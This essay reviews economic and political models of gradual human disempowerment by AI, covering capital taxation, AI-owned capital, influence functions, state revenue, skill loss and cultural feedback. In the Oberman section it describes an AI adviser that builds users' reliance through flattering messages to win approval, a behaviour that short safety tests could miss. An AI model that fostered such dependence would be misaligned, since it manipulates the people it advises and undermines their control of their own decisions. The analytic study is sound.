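Trammell and Patel propose a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners cannot avoid the tax by moving their capital. Albrecht, who also doubts that the labour share would reach zero, thinks workers would end up paying the tax. Suppose savers invest only if they keep 5 percent a year, after allowing for wear. With a 50 percent tax, machines must earn 10 percent before tax. Firms build fewer machines until the remaining ones earn that much, and workers with less equipment earn lower wages.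 Coordination between countries would not prevent this, because savers could still spend their money instead of investing it.

This objection is a good one while wages are most people's main income, but it leaves out what the government does with the revenue, which could be worth more to a household than the wages it loses. Wossnig models a related cost by assuming that AI companies supply less AI when governments tax them. Output falls to about 78 percent of its untaxed level, while revenue as a share of output barely changes. The size of the output loss is only illustrative, partly because he caps it.

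Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, derive a condition under which all national income would go to owners of capital, and favour a tax-funded basic income. The economist Tom Holden instead suggested taxing consumption, arguing that what people consume matters more than what they own. A flat consumption tax paid back equally to everyone need not discourage saving, and Trammell and Patel accept that it could make after-tax incomes more equal. But an owner pays no consumption tax while she reinvests everything, and her holdings keep growing. Whether that matters depends on what ownership brings besides consumption, such as control of companies or political power.

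A more radical reply is that capital might earn nothing. *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) quotes Jones, an economist, on two ways this could happen. If people remain essential to production, a huge increase in capital would make each machine almost worthless. If machines can replace people completely, capital might become so abundant that it is free, like air. The post presents this as a thought experiment rather than a prediction.

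The second case would not help workers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that if free machines can do everything a worker does, her wage falls to zero too. Income would then go to owners of whatever was still scarce. Wossnig's mature economy is a partial example, because ordinary machines earn almost nothing for their owners while the AI's intellectual property still earns a rent.

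### Inequality among people and people's share of the whole

The Gini coefficient for a group's wealth does not depend on how much the group owns in total. If one family owned all the world's capital, the coefficient would be close to 1, but people would still own all of it. If AI systems owned 99 percent and people divided the rest equally, the coefficient among people would be 0.

Wossnig's results show the same problem on a national scale. The country's wealth Gini is about 0.60 when residents own the AI and about 0.54 when foreigners own it. The country looks more equal under foreign ownership because the Gini no longer includes the richest owner, even though the country has lost most of its capital.

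Trammell and Patel worry mainly about inequality among people and expect the heirs of today's rich to own the capital of the future. In a comment on their essay, Kulveit says AI systems will probably own it instead. He expects rapid change to create new kinds of capital faster than ordinary funds can include them, and he thinks AI systems will know better than people which ones to buy. Zvi similarly thinks that if the law allowed AI systems to own property, they would end up with nearly all of it, because they would be the best investors.

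Trammell and Patel's own reasoning about patient savers supports this concern. An AI system has no children or retirement to pay for, so it could reinvest everything it earns. Suppose AI systems own 1 percent of all capital and reinvest all of a 20 percent annual return, while people earn the same return and spend half of it. AI systems would own half of all capital after 53 years and 99 percent after 106 years.

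During the first 53 years, people's wealth also grows about 156-fold. If everyone's wealth grows at the same rate, the Gini coefficient among people doesn't change. This would be an extreme version of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, if ownership still brought control by then. Neither a poverty rate nor a measure of inequality among people would reveal it.

Neither Wossnig nor Trammell and Patel model AI systems that own capital, but a modeller could add them to Wossnig's accounts with few changes. His foreign owner already receives the rent and, in the most extreme case, spends all of it on shares rather than goods. Replacing that owner with AI systems would leave the 70 percent figure the same, but people would then own only the remaining 30 percent.

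## Can a model show economic power becoming political influence?

If AI makes a small group of owners very rich, voters can still tax them, as long as governments keep doing what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments might stop, either because companies use their AI profits to secure rules that make them even richer, or because a state funded by taxes on those profits no longer needs its citizens.

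The two problems need different remedies. A generous basic income would leave people with money to donate to parties and campaigns, but it would not make the state need the people who receive it.

To model either idea, a researcher has to choose an influence function, a rule that turns a group's income, wealth or size into weight in political decisions. "One person, one vote" and "one dollar, one vote" are both influence functions.

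### One economy, four influence functions

A small example shows how much depends on this choice. Workers own no capital and earn the labour share, *s*, while owners earn the rest. The government taxes capital income and pays the money to workers. The tax rate is half the workers' political weight, *w*, which runs from 0 to 1. After the transfers, workers' share of national income is

$$y=s+0.5\,w\,(1-s)$$

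Now suppose AI lowers the labour share from 0.6 to 0.2. If only votes count and every worker keeps their vote, *w* is always 1. The tax rate stays at 50 percent, and workers end up with 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60 of all income, down from 0.80.

If money buys influence, workers' weight might equal their income share, *y*. That share starts at 0.75 and drops to 0.50 when the labour share falls, which lowers workers' weight and therefore the tax rate. The lower tax rate reduces their income share further, to 0.40, then 0.36, then 0.34. This is a positive feedback, but each fall is only 40 percent as large as the one before, so the share settles at 0.33.

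If the state responds to workers only because it needs their labour, their political weight might equal the labour share. Transfers would then bring them no influence, and they would end up with a weight of 0.28.

Influence might also have a threshold. Suppose workers have full political weight when they receive at least 0.4 of national income and none when they receive less, perhaps because they can no longer pay for unions, parties and newspapers. With a labour share of 0.2, there are then two stable outcomes. In one, a tax on owners raises workers' income to 0.60 of the total, so they have full weight and vote to keep the tax. In the other, workers receive 0.20 and have no weight, so nobody taxes the owners and workers' share stays the same.

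The table gives workers' income share after transfers at four levels of the labour share.

| Labour share | Weight always 1 | Weight equals income share | Weight equals labour share | Threshold at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.60 or 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.53 or 0.05 |

The technology is the same within each row, so whether workers keep most of the income or lose nearly all of it depends only on the influence function.

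The result also depends on where the threshold is set. With the threshold at 0.4, workers never lose their influence through gradual automation, because workers with full weight always receive at least half of all income. Only a shock could take it away, such as a government suspending the transfers for a few years. With the threshold at 0.6, workers lose their influence as soon as the labour share falls below 0.2. Their income share then drops from 0.60 to under 0.20, and they regain their weight only if the labour share returns to 0.6.

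### Votes granted to prevent a revolt

Some models derive political influence from a conflict between groups, which is more informative than choosing a formula for it. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would then tax them because the elites feared revolution and could not make a believable promise to share their wealth in any other way.

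The model has a rich elite and a poor majority. The poor can revolt in some years but not others. A revolt destroys part of the economy and gives the poor the rest. The elite can respond to the threat by paying transfers that year or by permanently giving everyone the vote.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the elite chooses. Four fifths of the people are poor, with an income of 50 a year each, and the elite have 300 each, so the average is 100. Taxes can't exceed 40 percent, because people would then move their work into the untaxed household economy. At that rate, with the revenue shared equally, the poor have 70 each and the elite 220. A revolt would leave each poor person with 65 a year forever and the elite with nothing. Everyone values income in any year at 90 percent of the same income a year earlier.

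If the poor can threaten revolt in nine years out of ten, they can count on transfers nearly every year. Those transfers are worth a steady income of 68 to them, more than the 65 they would get from a revolt, so the elite can keep power by paying. If the threat arises only one year in ten, transfers that stop when the threat passes are worth a steady income of 54. The poor would revolt, so the elite give them the vote, and the poor get 70 every year.

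In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a permanently strong workers' movement makes voting rights less likely. They use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state without real democracy while Britain and France extended the vote.

Acemoglu and Robinson's historical case is strongest for Britain. Riots preceded the reforms of 1832 and 1867, and Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first, told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." They also consider three rival explanations: that the elite's values changed, that factions within the elite competed for new supporters, and that the middle class drove reform. They accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women.

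The model computes which concession the elite will make. It assumes that every revolt succeeds and that nobody can take the vote away once it has been granted. The second assumption rules out political disempowerment in any country that is already a democracy.

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) drops that assumption and lets the elite stage a coup. In this model, very unequal societies are less likely to remain democratic and may switch repeatedly between regimes. Inequality still pushes the elite to extend the vote, as in the earlier model, but it also gives them a reason to take it back. If the elite's incomes in the example rose to 900 while the poor stayed at 50, democratic taxation would cost each member of the elite 272 a year instead of 80. Buchheim and Ulbricht have since extended the 2000 model to study sequences of reforms and revolts.

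None of this work is about AI. In these models, the poor have power because they can seize property, and that power doesn't depend on the labour share. A modeller could represent automated police and armies by lowering what the poor gain from a revolt. Once a revolt in the example yields less than 50 a year, the poor have no reason to attempt one, and the elite no longer need to offer them transfers or votes. This would be true however much people still earned from work, so on this account automating the police could matter more for political influence than automating office work.

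### Donations that buy subsidies

An agent-based model can show money turning into policy one election at a time. Wright and Sengupta (2015), in *Modeling Oligarchs' Campaign Donations and Ideological Preferences with Simulated Agent-Based Spatial Elections*, simulate five oligarchs, who run firms in the same industry, along with two parties and 100 voters. Each party takes a position on ordinary left–right politics and another on a subsidy that voters would pay to the oligarchs. Every round has five steps:

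1. The oligarchs donate to whichever party offers the larger subsidy. An oligarch whose profit rose after the last change in donations makes the same change again.
2. Voters choose the party that seems closest to their own views. Donations pay for campaigning, which makes a party seem closer than it is.
3. The winning party sets the tax, and the money goes from voters to oligarchs.
4. Voters who notice a high tax start to pay more attention to the subsidy. The others gradually forget about it.
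5. Each party moves again in the direction that last won it votes, or tries a different one.

The parties try only to win votes, not to please donors. They still offer subsidies because, when few voters are paying attention, donations win more votes than the subsidies lose.

Wright and Sengupta then vary how rich the oligarchs are. The average tax rate is 0.08 when oligarchs earn 2 percent of all income, 0.10 when they earn 5 percent, and 0.13 when they earn 10 percent. Richer oligarchs also donate a larger share of their income, so their donations rise almost ninefold from the lowest case to the highest. The tax rate rises by about two thirds over the same range, so influence in the model grows much more slowly with spending than it would under "one dollar, one vote".

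It is flat partly because voters react against high taxes. When a party with a very high tax wins, more voters notice the subsidy, and the party either lowers the tax or loses office. Voters who remember high taxes for longer pay lower taxes on average. Many informal accounts of rich companies capturing the state leave out this negative feedback.

However, the oligarchs' income before subsidies never changes, so a subsidy won this year does not pay for larger donations next year. The spiral that Kulveit and colleagues describe therefore cannot occur in the model. A modeller could add it fairly easily, but the voters' growing attention would counteract it. Which effect was stronger would depend on how strongly campaigning sways voters and how quickly voters forget, and Wright and Sengupta choose both of these numbers themselves.

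Some results also come from the parties' simple rule for changing position. More attention from voters lowers the tax only up to a point. When Wright and Sengupta fix attention at a very high level, the tax rises again, because the losing party gains no votes from a small step in either direction and so moves aimlessly. Real parties would presumably notice how unpopular the subsidy was.

Wright and Sengupta compare the model with ten years of monthly Gallup polls on support for the two main American parties. In a version where two thirds of voters are loyal to one side, support shifts by an average of 2.28 points a month, the same as in the polls. In the basic version, which produced most of the results above, it shifts by about 8 points. This comparison tests only how quickly support shifts between the parties, so a model could match the polls perfectly and still be wrong about what donations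 buy.

### Power defined as a share of income

Two papers by the economist Pascal Stiefenhofer simply define power as income. The earlier one, *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, counts only labour income. In its model, the human wage falls at a speed set by a constant, λ, which the paper does not estimate. If the human and AGI wages start from the same scale and AGI does half the work, people keep 61 percent of the power when λ is 1 and 22 percent when it is 3.

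The paper says the fall in the wage comes from its production model, but the two don't match. In that model the wage is proportional to

$$L^{\beta-1}$$

where *L* is the amount of human labour and β is between 0 and 1. The paper concludes that the wage goes to zero as firms stop employing people. The formula implies the opposite. With β at 0.5, cutting the workforce to a quarter doubles the wage of those who remain.

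Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, adds capital and proposes a "power shift" index, which is the fraction of all income that goes to AGI labour and AGI-owned capital. In the version with a Cobb-Douglas production function, where the elasticity of substitution is 1, the index simplifies to

$$S=\frac{\beta+\delta}{\alpha+\beta+\gamma+\delta}$$

The four letters are fixed numbers that set the importance of human labour (α), AGI labour (β), human-owned capital (γ) and AGI-owned capital (δ). If they are 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, AGI has 30 percent of the power whether there is one AGI system or a billion. Power can shift in this version only if the modeller changes the numbers, but with other elasticities it can shift for the same reasons the labour share does.

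The index also counts all human-owned capital as human power, even if one person owns it all. Stiefenhofer warns about such concentration and recommends AI dividends and progressive taxes, but his equations include no government to introduce them or voters to demand them. The papers calculate how income divides between people and machines under various assumptions, but not whether that division has any political effect.

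### A wargame about Britain

In *Will AI kill capitalism?*, the journalist Paul Mason (2026) describes a simulation he built that does include a state and an electorate. It is a game between five factions in Britain: the state, established companies, workers, the American AI giants, and China. Over six electoral cycles up to 2060, each faction chooses tactics that range from coexistence to a mass strike or a ban on corporate ownership of AI. The factions remember what failed and can bear grudges. Mason played the game with people and also ran it tens of thousands of times on a computer.

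One rule links public opinion to government policy. If support for democratic, centrist government falls below 40 percent of the electorate, the state has to side with either domestic companies or the American giants against the other. This is a threshold, as in the last column of the table above, and the article gives no evidence for the 40 percent figure.

Mason reports that no run produced a stable capitalism by 2060. In almost all cases where the state stayed democratic, it sided with workers and domestic companies and resisted the AI giants, even though this meant accepting second-rate British AI. In many runs Britain became "post-capitalist", an outcome Mason had predicted in 2015.

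The result for democratic states goes against the disempowerment hypothesis. Wages collapse and the treasury comes to rely on corporation tax, yet the government still courts workers because it needs their votes. Whether this is a finding or an assumption depends on how the game turns votes into decisions. Mason says he could not get a stable capitalism "no matter how hard I tweaked the starting values", but changing the starting values is a weaker test than changing the rules. Tens of thousands of runs under one set of rules show what those rules imply, and a mistake in the rules could affect every run.

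*Cognitive Scaffolds for a Human Future* (Pabo, 2025) divides society more finely, into 34 groups that include venture capitalists, parents, regulators and robots. Pabo calls this an agent-based model of AI's risks to democracy, but it involves no computation. He considers society too complex for "any formal, mathematical approach" and asks readers to think through how each group would act and how the others would respond. That exercise may be useful, but its conclusion, that AI will benefit society only if the good side effects of selfish behaviour outweigh the bad ones, follows almost directly from his assumption that everyone acts selfishly.

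### What happens to the state's revenue

The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent fiscal watchdog, has made a more careful calculation for one part of the argument, the state's dependence on taxing wages. In one scenario in its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), wages and salaries fall from 40 percent of GDP in 2030–31 to 20 percent in 2075–76, with GDP the same as in the baseline. Tax revenue falls from 38 percent of GDP to just under 35 percent.

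The arithmetic is simple. On average the government collects 46 percent of wages and salaries in tax but only 27 percent of profits. Moving 20 percent of GDP from wages to profits therefore costs it

$$20\times(0.46-0.27)=3.8$$

percent of GDP. The halving of the wage share is an assumption, which the OBR places at the upper end of what economists have explored. It also assumes that tax rates stay the same and that existing taxes reach all the new profits. If companies moved those profits abroad, or if unemployment raised welfare spending, public finances would be in a worse state.

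Mason describes this scenario as AI "cratering tax receipts and triggering mass unemployment", which is stronger than what the OBR published. The OBR attributes the lower wage share to fewer jobs, weaker bargaining power or both, and gives no unemployment rate. Even without a fall in the wage share, it projects that public spending will grow from 40 to 49 percent of GDP, largely because of health care and pensions. The lost revenue is less than half as large as that increase. Mason also understates the possible benefits. He gives the OBR's highest estimate of the productivity gain as 0.8 percent over ten years, but the estimate is 0.8 percentage points every year for a decade, or roughly 8 percent in total.

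The sources of the revenue are more informative about disempowerment than the total. At the OBR's tax rates, wages supply nearly half of all tax revenue at the start of the scenario and only about a quarter at the end. If wages disappeared entirely, the government would, by the same calculation, still collect about 30 percent of GDP in tax. A state could thus remain solvent while hardly depending on anyone's work, and a model used only to detect a budget crisis would show little cause for alarm.

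Korinek and Lockwood (2025) consider a more extreme future in which taxes on human consumption also fail to raise enough revenue. Governments could rely on these taxes as AI displaces labour. But if autonomous AGI systems later absorb a growing share of resources, human consumption would become too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AGI systems. This would restore revenue, but it would also remove the state's last fiscal reason to care whether its citizens prosper.

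### What evidence could settle the influence function?

Data on past policy decisions are the most direct evidence. Wright and Sengupta summarise a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), which found that economic elites and business groups had an independent influence on American policy and that the median voter did not. If so, the typical voter's influence would already be close to zero, even though labour still receives about 60 percent of income.

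Other political scientists dispute this reading. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) reexamined the data and found that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about nine in ten proposals. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time. When both groups want the same policy, its adoption doesn't show which group had influence, so the rare disagreements are the best evidence available for estimating an influence function. Heavy taxes on AI profits could make such disagreements much more common.

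American institutions serve ordinary people tolerably well, even though ordinary voters have little direct say over policy if Gilens and Page are right. One possible explanation, which fits part of the disempowerment argument, is that the need for people's work protects them more than their votes do. Another is that the rich mostly want the same policies as everyone else.

Comparisons between countries don't settle the question either. With a weight of 1 and a poorer majority, voters would be expected to use democracy to reduce inequality. But Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson concluded that democracy does not uniformly lower after-tax inequality, and that it can also change the economy in ways that increase inequality. Dani Rodrik, whose work Acemoglu and Robinson cite elsewhere, found that democracies tend to have higher wages and a higher labour share. If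 democracy raises the labour share, a correlation between the two would partly reflect politics shaping the economy, and a modeller who used it to set an influence function would overstate the economy's effect on politics.

Oil-funded states are the closest existing example of governments that can function without their citizens' taxes. Michael Ross (2001) found that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic than otherwise similar countries. His results gave some support to the ideas that low taxes and generous spending reduce demands for representation, and that oil money pays for stronger security forces.

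Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that oil producers may have been undemocratic for other reasons. They followed individual countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century, and found that growing oil income generally did not make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that oil began to hold back democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil revenue that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the political effect of AI profits would depend on whether private companies keep them and can use them to buy influence, or the government collects them and could stop depending on taxpayers.

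Norway and the Gulf monarchies show why the shape of the function is hard to identify. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and oil has not weakened its voters' control of the government. The Gulf monarchies had powerful rulers before the oil boom and still have them. A threshold could produce this pattern, with each country staying on the side where it began. So could constant weights that differ between countries for historical reasons unrelated to revenue. These explanations lead to opposite forecasts for a democracy whose labour share falls a long way. No oil state provides a test, because even the richest still needs people to staff its army, police and ministries.

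People might also act before they lose their influence. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* argues that democratic institutions should respond early to mass unemployment, and quotes the policy researcher Miranda Bogen, who expects popular resistance and several feedback loops instead of movement "in a straight line". In the example with a threshold at 0.6, voters who raised the maximum tax rate from 50 to 60 percent while they still had full weight would receive at least 0.60 of national income whatever happened to the labour share. If they waited until the labour share had fallen below 0.2, they would have no weight left to raise the tax rate.

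## Can a model show influence lost through culture and delegation, and lost for good?

The fifth link of the disempowerment argument is that culture and everyday decisions pass to AI, and the sixth is that people cannot undo their losses. Incomes are a poor measure of either, so models of these links track skill, reliance on advice, the quality of what people write and similar quantities. Only a few such models exist, most from 2026.

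### What irreversible means in a model

A loss is irreversible in a model if it persists after the modeller removes its cause. In the earlier example with two stable outcomes, a temporary halt to transfers could make workers lose their political weight permanently.

Slow recovery can look like permanent loss. If people who start practising again regain 5 percent of their missing skill each year, they need about 14 years to close half the gap and 45 years to close nine tenths of it. A simulation that ended after ten years would still show most of the loss, although none of it was permanent. To tell them apart, the modeller has to remove the cause and keep running the model until nothing changes.

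A loss can also look permanent because the modeller has left out recovery. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models the capacity of human institutions to contest AI decisions, *C*, as

$$C_{t+1}=C_t\,(1-0.08\,D_t-0.09\,U_t)$$

where *D* is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and *U* is 1 in years when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Nothing in this equation can raise *C*. Ten years of full delegation and disuse leave 16 percent of the original capacity, and if a government then banned AI, the figure would stay at 16 percent forever.

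Sahoo reports that capacity falls below a point of no return under every set of parameters tried, after 8 to 50 years. This is unsurprising because the parameters affect only how fast *C* falls. The rates come from studies of outsourcing and skill loss, but the historical check is weak. According to Sahoo, American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending. Those percentages can't be right, because total federal spending is trillions of dollars a year.

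### Skills that people stop using

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, do include recovery. In their model, human capability *H* runs from 0 to 1 and changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\alpha(H+0.01)(1-H)(1-D)-\beta HD$$

where *D* is again the share of tasks that people delegate. The first term is learning, which happens only on tasks people still do and goes faster if they already know something. The second is forgetting. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate too.

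Park and colleagues set the rate of forgetting, β, from four studies. In one, students who had used GPT-4 for four sessions scored 17 percent lower than other students on exams without it. Each study supplies one number for one parameter, so the model would have fitted any result. A more demanding test uses mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. With three parameters, the model reproduces the scores closely, but much else changed in those countries between 2003 and 2022, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause.

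Their most striking prediction is that human capability collapses suddenly once AI reaches about 85 percent of expert level. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not this threshold.

The paper also describes dependence as practically irreversible, with a recovery time of roughly 100/α. Its equation implies that recovery is slow but takes much less time than that. If people with no skill stop delegating altogether, each bit of skill they regain speeds up further learning, and they reach half of full capability after about 4.6/α.

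The result is different if the AI stays available but gets worse. Suppose it drops from 95 to 10 percent of expert level after people have lost all their skill. They still do better by delegating, so they never practise and never regain it. So whether the loss is irreversible in this model depends on whether the modeller removes the AI or makes it worse.

A population can also get stuck because people copy whoever is doing best at the moment. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) simulates 4,000 people who work either alone or with AI. People who work alone get a benefit equal to their current skill, which rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 with AI use. People who work with AI get a fixed benefit, reduced by up to 0.25 as more people use AI and their work becomes more alike.

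If the benefit is 0.6, working alone and using AI can each last once everyone does it. When everyone works alone, they all earn 1, and the first person to try AI earns 0.6, so few people copy her. When everyone uses AI, they all earn 0.35, and the first person to try working alone earns nothing because she has no skill left.

Frigerio and colleagues first solve a simplified version in which everyone has average skill. The population switches to AI when the benefit rises above 0.925 and switches back only when it falls below 0.325. When they simulate people with individual skills that change about as fast as people change their way of working, these thresholds are roughly 0.96 and 0.79. If the benefit rose to 1 and a tax then brought it down to 0.6, the population would remain dependent on AI in the simplified version but recover in the simulation.

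The individuals recover more easily because those who still work alone stay in practice and set a profitable example. With Frigerio and colleagues' values, the net strength of the feedback towards AI use is

$$\frac{1}{1+\rho}-0.25$$

where ρ is the speed at which skills change relative to how often people switch. It is 0.75 when ρ is close to 0, 0.25 when ρ is 1, and zero when ρ is 3, by which point the trap has gone. But a high ρ also splits the population into very skilled people and very dependent ones.

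These people stay trapped only because they consider just their current earnings. Any of them could escape by continuing to practise alone, and would eventually earn 1, nearly three times what AI users earn, whatever everyone else did.

Frigerio and colleagues chose their parameter values for illustration, and the close agreement they report is between their simulation and their own theory. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a similar process and likewise presents its rule for how skill changes as a modelling choice, not an empirical claim.

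### An adviser whose influence grows with use

People can lose control of their decisions before they lose any skill. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Adam Oberman of McGill University models the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows an AI's advice, ε:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. A flattering message might have a high η, and a plain answer has an η of zero.

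The adviser in the model tries to win approval. In Oberman's example, a message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval by 0.1 immediately. It also raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round because a reliant person questions the answers less. The adviser values approval in each round at 95 percent of its value in the round before.

In a conversation of 15 rounds, the later gains from an early message that builds reliance are at most 0.097, so the adviser gives plain answers. In 16 rounds the gains are 0.102, and the adviser starts building reliance. If the relationship has no fixed end and reliance never fades, it continues doing so for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice about 47 percent of the time. A safety test with short conversations could therefore miss this behaviour.

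Reliance is permanent by assumption if δ is zero, but if δ is 2 percent, it halves within 35 rounds once the adviser returns to plain answers. The consequences of the advice can outlast the reliance. A woman who sold her business because the AI recommended it does not get it back when she stops listening to the AI. Oberman proves that neither a cap on influence nor a regular wipe of the AI's memory undoes this kind of loss.

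He calls the equation "deliberately a caricature" and does not fit it to data. A cap on influence might not work across a whole society, because the officials enforcing it might be taking AI advice themselves.

### Two attempts to model culture

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model human thinking (*H*), the quality of shared data (*Q*) and the capability of AI models (*M*). Leaving out outside help and merging some constants, the version they simulate is

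$$\frac{dH}{dt}=a(1-u)-buH,\qquad \frac{dQ}{dt}=cH-duM,\qquad \frac{dM}{dt}=eQ-fuM$$

where *u* is the fraction of their thinking that people hand to AI. Human thought improves the data and good data improves the models, while text written by AI makes both worse.

Wu and colleagues describe three regimes. In "co-evolutionary enhancement", people, data and models all improve. In "fragile equilibrium", they level off, with help from measures such as education and data curation. In "degenerative convergence", human thinking and data quality decline, and the models settle into less varied output.

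*M* does not appear in the equation for *H*, so the loop the paper describes, from people to data to models and back to people, isn't closed. Better AI never leads people to think less unless the modeller raises *u*. For any fixed *u* above zero, the system has a single resting point and always returns to it. If *a* and *b* are equal, *H* settles at 1 when *u* is 0.5, falls to 0.25 when *u* is raised to 0.8, and returns to 1 when *u* is brought back to 0.5.

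Wu and colleagues report a critical value of *u* beyond which the healthy state becomes unstable, but these equations have no such value. The three regimes come from three choices of parameters. Wu and colleagues describe their model as a conceptual framework that nobody has validated against data. To study irreversible decline, a modeller could let *u* depend on *H* and *M*, much as delegation depends on relative capability in Park and colleagues' model.

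*Do AI Agents Trump Human Agency?* is the other attempt, an agent-based model explained in a companion post, *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*. The agents are cooperators, defectors, free riders and "super-reciprocators", who amplify cooperation. The model varies how crowded the agents are and how many resources they have, and tracks 12 measures, including how closely their behaviour converges. Cooperation lasts only when resources are at least 6 on the model's scale, and crowding breaks up consensus.

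The author concludes that the space for human agency shrinks as artificial agents become better at aligning with one another. The simulation contains no humans, so this conclusion is an analogy. The results don't obviously support it either, because the measure of convergence stays between 0.28 and 0.37 under all conditions. The published abstract gives about 157,000 as the number of iterations, while the post gives it as the number of agents. To test the claim, a modeller would have to add people and record how often their choices changed the outcome.

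### What happens when losses spread

None of these models connects culture to wages or elections with an equation, although the sixth link depends on such connections. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues in words that culture is "the entry point of the disempowerment spiral": bad culture produces bad politics, which leads to bad regulation of the economy, which speeds up AI adoption. Sahoo describes a similar cascade, but Sahoo's equations contain only capacity, delegation and the pull of attention-grabbing crises.

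A small example shows what a connection would add. Suppose AI directly costs people 10 points of influence out of 100 in the economy and 10 in culture, and each point lost in one costs another *k* points in the other. The total loss in each is

$$\frac{10}{1-k}$$

points, up to a maximum of 100. It is 10 if *k* is 0, 20 if *k* is 0.5, 50 if *k* is 0.8 and 100 if *k* is 0.9.

Links between domains always enlarge the losses in this example, but as long as *k* is below 1, people regain everything if the direct effect of AI disappears. If the links are strong enough that *k* is above 1, a total loss in each domain sustains the loss in the other, and people regain nothing.

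Modellers choose these strengths by judgment. Even within a single domain, Park and colleagues set the pressure to delegate when others do so to 0.5 because they consider that a moderate effect. A value for *k* would be harder to justify, since it needs a common unit for influence over the economy and influence over culture. The estimate would also have to be precise, because raising *k* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the loss.

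### What if people resist?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual disempowerment scenarios contain only positive feedback. Kulveit and colleagues describe losses of influence that cause more losses, and he thinks they treat people as onlookers.

Jedlička wants scenarios to include changes in how people interpret AI. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and people may similarly respond to what they expect AI to do long before it happens. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if the real cause was bad management. Jedlička mentions the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. He also expects people whose jobs depend on the AI industry to oppose such movements, and outcomes to differ between the United States, Europe and China.

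Jedlička calls it a "social singularity" when expectations of advanced AI provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. Predicting disempowerment could then help prevent it.

In the example above, resistance lowers *k*. If each point lost in one domain provokes people to win back 0.3 points in the other, *k* falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the total loss falls from 50 points to 20. A simulation that leaves out resistance could therefore overstate the danger considerably. The crowding effect in Frigerio and colleagues' model is a negative feedback, but it works through the value of original work and involves no politics.

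Jedlička's description of Kulveit and colleagues is somewhat unfair. They ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily." The companies that lobby for automation can also use their profits to shape public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether the state could protect culture from AI, and warn that a government with the power to do so would gain more control over what citizens think. AI surveillance might also let a government predict unrest and stop it early.

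They add that refusing AI puts people at a disadvantage once most cultural life runs through it. This would turn the short-sightedness in Frigerio and colleagues' model into a coordination problem. Suppose a skilled person working without AI earns 1 when nobody uses it but 0.2 when everyone else does, because her audience has moved elsewhere. AI users earn 0.35, so even someone who practised until she was skilled would earn less by giving up AI on her own. Everyone would be better off if they all stopped using AI together, and they might all know it.

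Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model, which Jedlička cites, shows how a small change in one person's willingness to protest can prevent a mass protest. Suppose 100 people object to something equally but differ in how many others must protest before they join. The first needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up protesting. If the second person is deterred slightly and waits for two others, only the first protests, although everyone's opinion of the issue is the same as before.

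This fits both Jedlička's expectation that revolts may come without warning and Kulveit and colleagues' fear that a state with good surveillance could prevent one by deterring very few people. The two sides disagree mainly about whether losing influence makes people's resistance stronger or weaker. Jedlička accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He offers no way to determine which effect would be stronger.

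### What a fuller simulation would have to measure

A simulation with both kinds of feedback would need a measure of influence that doesn't depend on income. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose counting the groups that can decide an outcome. In a committee of five that votes by majority, any three members can decide, so there are ten such groups. If AI systems take two seats, only one of the ten groups consists entirely of people.

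The count would miss some kinds of influence. If an AI chooses which proposals reach the committee, five human members can keep all their votes and still lose much of their control. Moon and Boudreaux treat losing control of the agenda as a separate way of losing agency. The simulation would also have to record who proposes the options and how often people reject them.

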